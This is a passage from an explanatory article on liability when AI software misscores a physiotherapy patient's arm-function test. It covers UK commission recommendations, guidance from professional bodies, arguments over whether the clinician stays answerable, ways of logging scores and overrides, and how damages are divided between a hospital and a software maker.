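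The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This did not change who would pay for the patient's broken wrist. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the warning about liability sinks but criticised the commission for making no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. The criticism is fair for software sold on its own, because the 1987 Act may not allow the patient a product claim. A contract can divide the bill between a hospital and a maker, but it cannot give the patient that claim.

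### What professional bodies tell therapists

The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, the UK professional body, reported that its input had helped shape the commission's recommendations. According to its guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action*, the society's liability policy does not specifically mention AI, but the society considers AI use to be within the scope of physiotherapy practice. That is reassuring for a private practitioner, who has no NHS employer to pay a claim. She should still ask the insurer whether the policy covers injuries caused by defective software as well as by her own mistakes.

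World Physiotherapy, the profession's global body, developed eight principles after a summit in Taipei in October 2026. They cover areas including accountability, transparency, professional capability and governance. According to its page *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy*, the principles do not require or encourage anyone to adopt AI, so a patient's lawyer could not use them to argue that a therapist had to use a scorer.

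The Australian Physiotherapy Association (2026) says physiotherapists must tell patients when AI is assisting in their care, explain its purpose and limits, obtain consent and document it. They should not present AI-generated content as entirely their own. For a joint score, this suggests that the patient's record should show both the score the software proposed and the therapist's decision. Consenting to the software does not mean agreeing to careless scoring.

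In the United States, state boards license physical therapists and can discipline them whether or not a patient sues. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy supports these boards and runs the licensing examination, but each board decides its own cases. A therapist needs to know her state's rules as well as malpractice law.

### Should the clinician remain answerable?

Those who want the licensed clinician to stay answerable argue that she knows more about the patient than the software does and has the authority to ignore its score. The software has only a video of an arm, while the therapist knows that the patient slept badly, has a sore shoulder and lives alone with high cupboards. If the therapist could blame the software, she might stop looking carefully, and the patient would lose the human check that many respondents to the commission wanted to keep. A single answerable person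 also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation.

Their opponents reply that the authority to reject a score is of little use to a therapist who lacks the time or information to tell when it is wrong. At xAARA's error rate, a full ARAT contains about one wrong score among 19, and reviewing every task to find it would take longer than giving the test the usual way. The therapist does not know which movements the software tends to misjudge unless the maker tells her, and an update may change them. The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the UK's health regulators, advises against making frontline staff solely responsible for such system-level risks. It uses the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

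The first side could answer that a therapist without time to check should refuse to use the software. Refusing is easier for a senior therapist than a new one. Participants in the commission's research warned that less experienced staff may not feel safe challenging an AI their organisation has endorsed.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the therapist could reasonably have caught the error. If the patient leaned far forward in plain view, the therapist should answer for missing it, because she was trained to notice it and doing so takes seconds. If the software had a hidden weakness that appeared only across hundreds of patients, the maker was in a much better position to find it. If the hospital scheduled only five minutes for the whole review, it created the risk. Holding the therapist responsible in all three cases would punish her for other people's decisions, but never holding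 her responsible would remove one reason for her to watch the patient.

A therapist can also be accountable without paying damages. She can owe her patient an honest explanation and her profession an account of her judgment, while the hospital and the tool's maker pay.

### Recording the first score, logging and sharing the cost

If the therapist enters her own score before seeing the software's, the record shows whether she changed it afterwards. Suppose she first gave the patient a 2 and changed it to a 3 after seeing the software's score. The software's error then contributed to the decision to cut therapy, and the patient has a stronger claim against the software's maker. If she had already given a 3, the software probably made no difference, and the maker has a good defence.

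Scoring first may also help the therapist with a jury. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about three quarters of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with just over half when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But the extra reading takes time, and Lee and Chew's experiment showed that scoring first doesn't prevent every error. A record that the therapist abandoned a correct score could also count against her.

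Hiding the software's score on only a random sample of tasks would take less work, but for most patients who later sue, the clinician would have recorded no score before seeing the software's.

Overrides are easy to log, but a log of overrides alone would have no entry for the first version of the fall, because the therapist accepted the score. A useful log would also include accepted scores, and would record the software version, its confidence, the final score and whether anyone played the video. Companies at the commission's meeting suggested building such logging into products, including signs of how heavily clinicians rely on them. Hospitals could then notice a therapist who accepts every score, or a kind of movement whose scores therapists keep correcting.

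The design of the log can influence scores. If the therapist has to type a reason for every override but can accept the AI's score with one click, she has another incentive to accept. Asking for a brief reason on a random sample of acceptances and overrides would avoid this. Therapists may also override less if they think managers will use the log to discipline them, so a hospital should decide in advance who can see it and for what purpose.

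Neither kind of record compensates the patient. Shared liability can, but how much she receives may depend on how the law divides it. Suppose her damages are £100,000 and a court finds the hospital 60% responsible and the maker 40%. Under English law, she can collect the full amount from the hospital, which can then recover £40,000 from the maker. If the maker is bankrupt, the hospital bears the loss. Some US states instead make each defendant pay only its own share, so the patient would lose the bankrupt maker's 40%.

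The English method is better for the patient, who had no say in which software the hospital bought. The hospital can protect itself by requiring the maker to carry insurance. The hospital should also resist a contract that makes it pay for everything, because a maker that never pays for wrong scores has less reason to find out why its software fails to detect a patient leaning.
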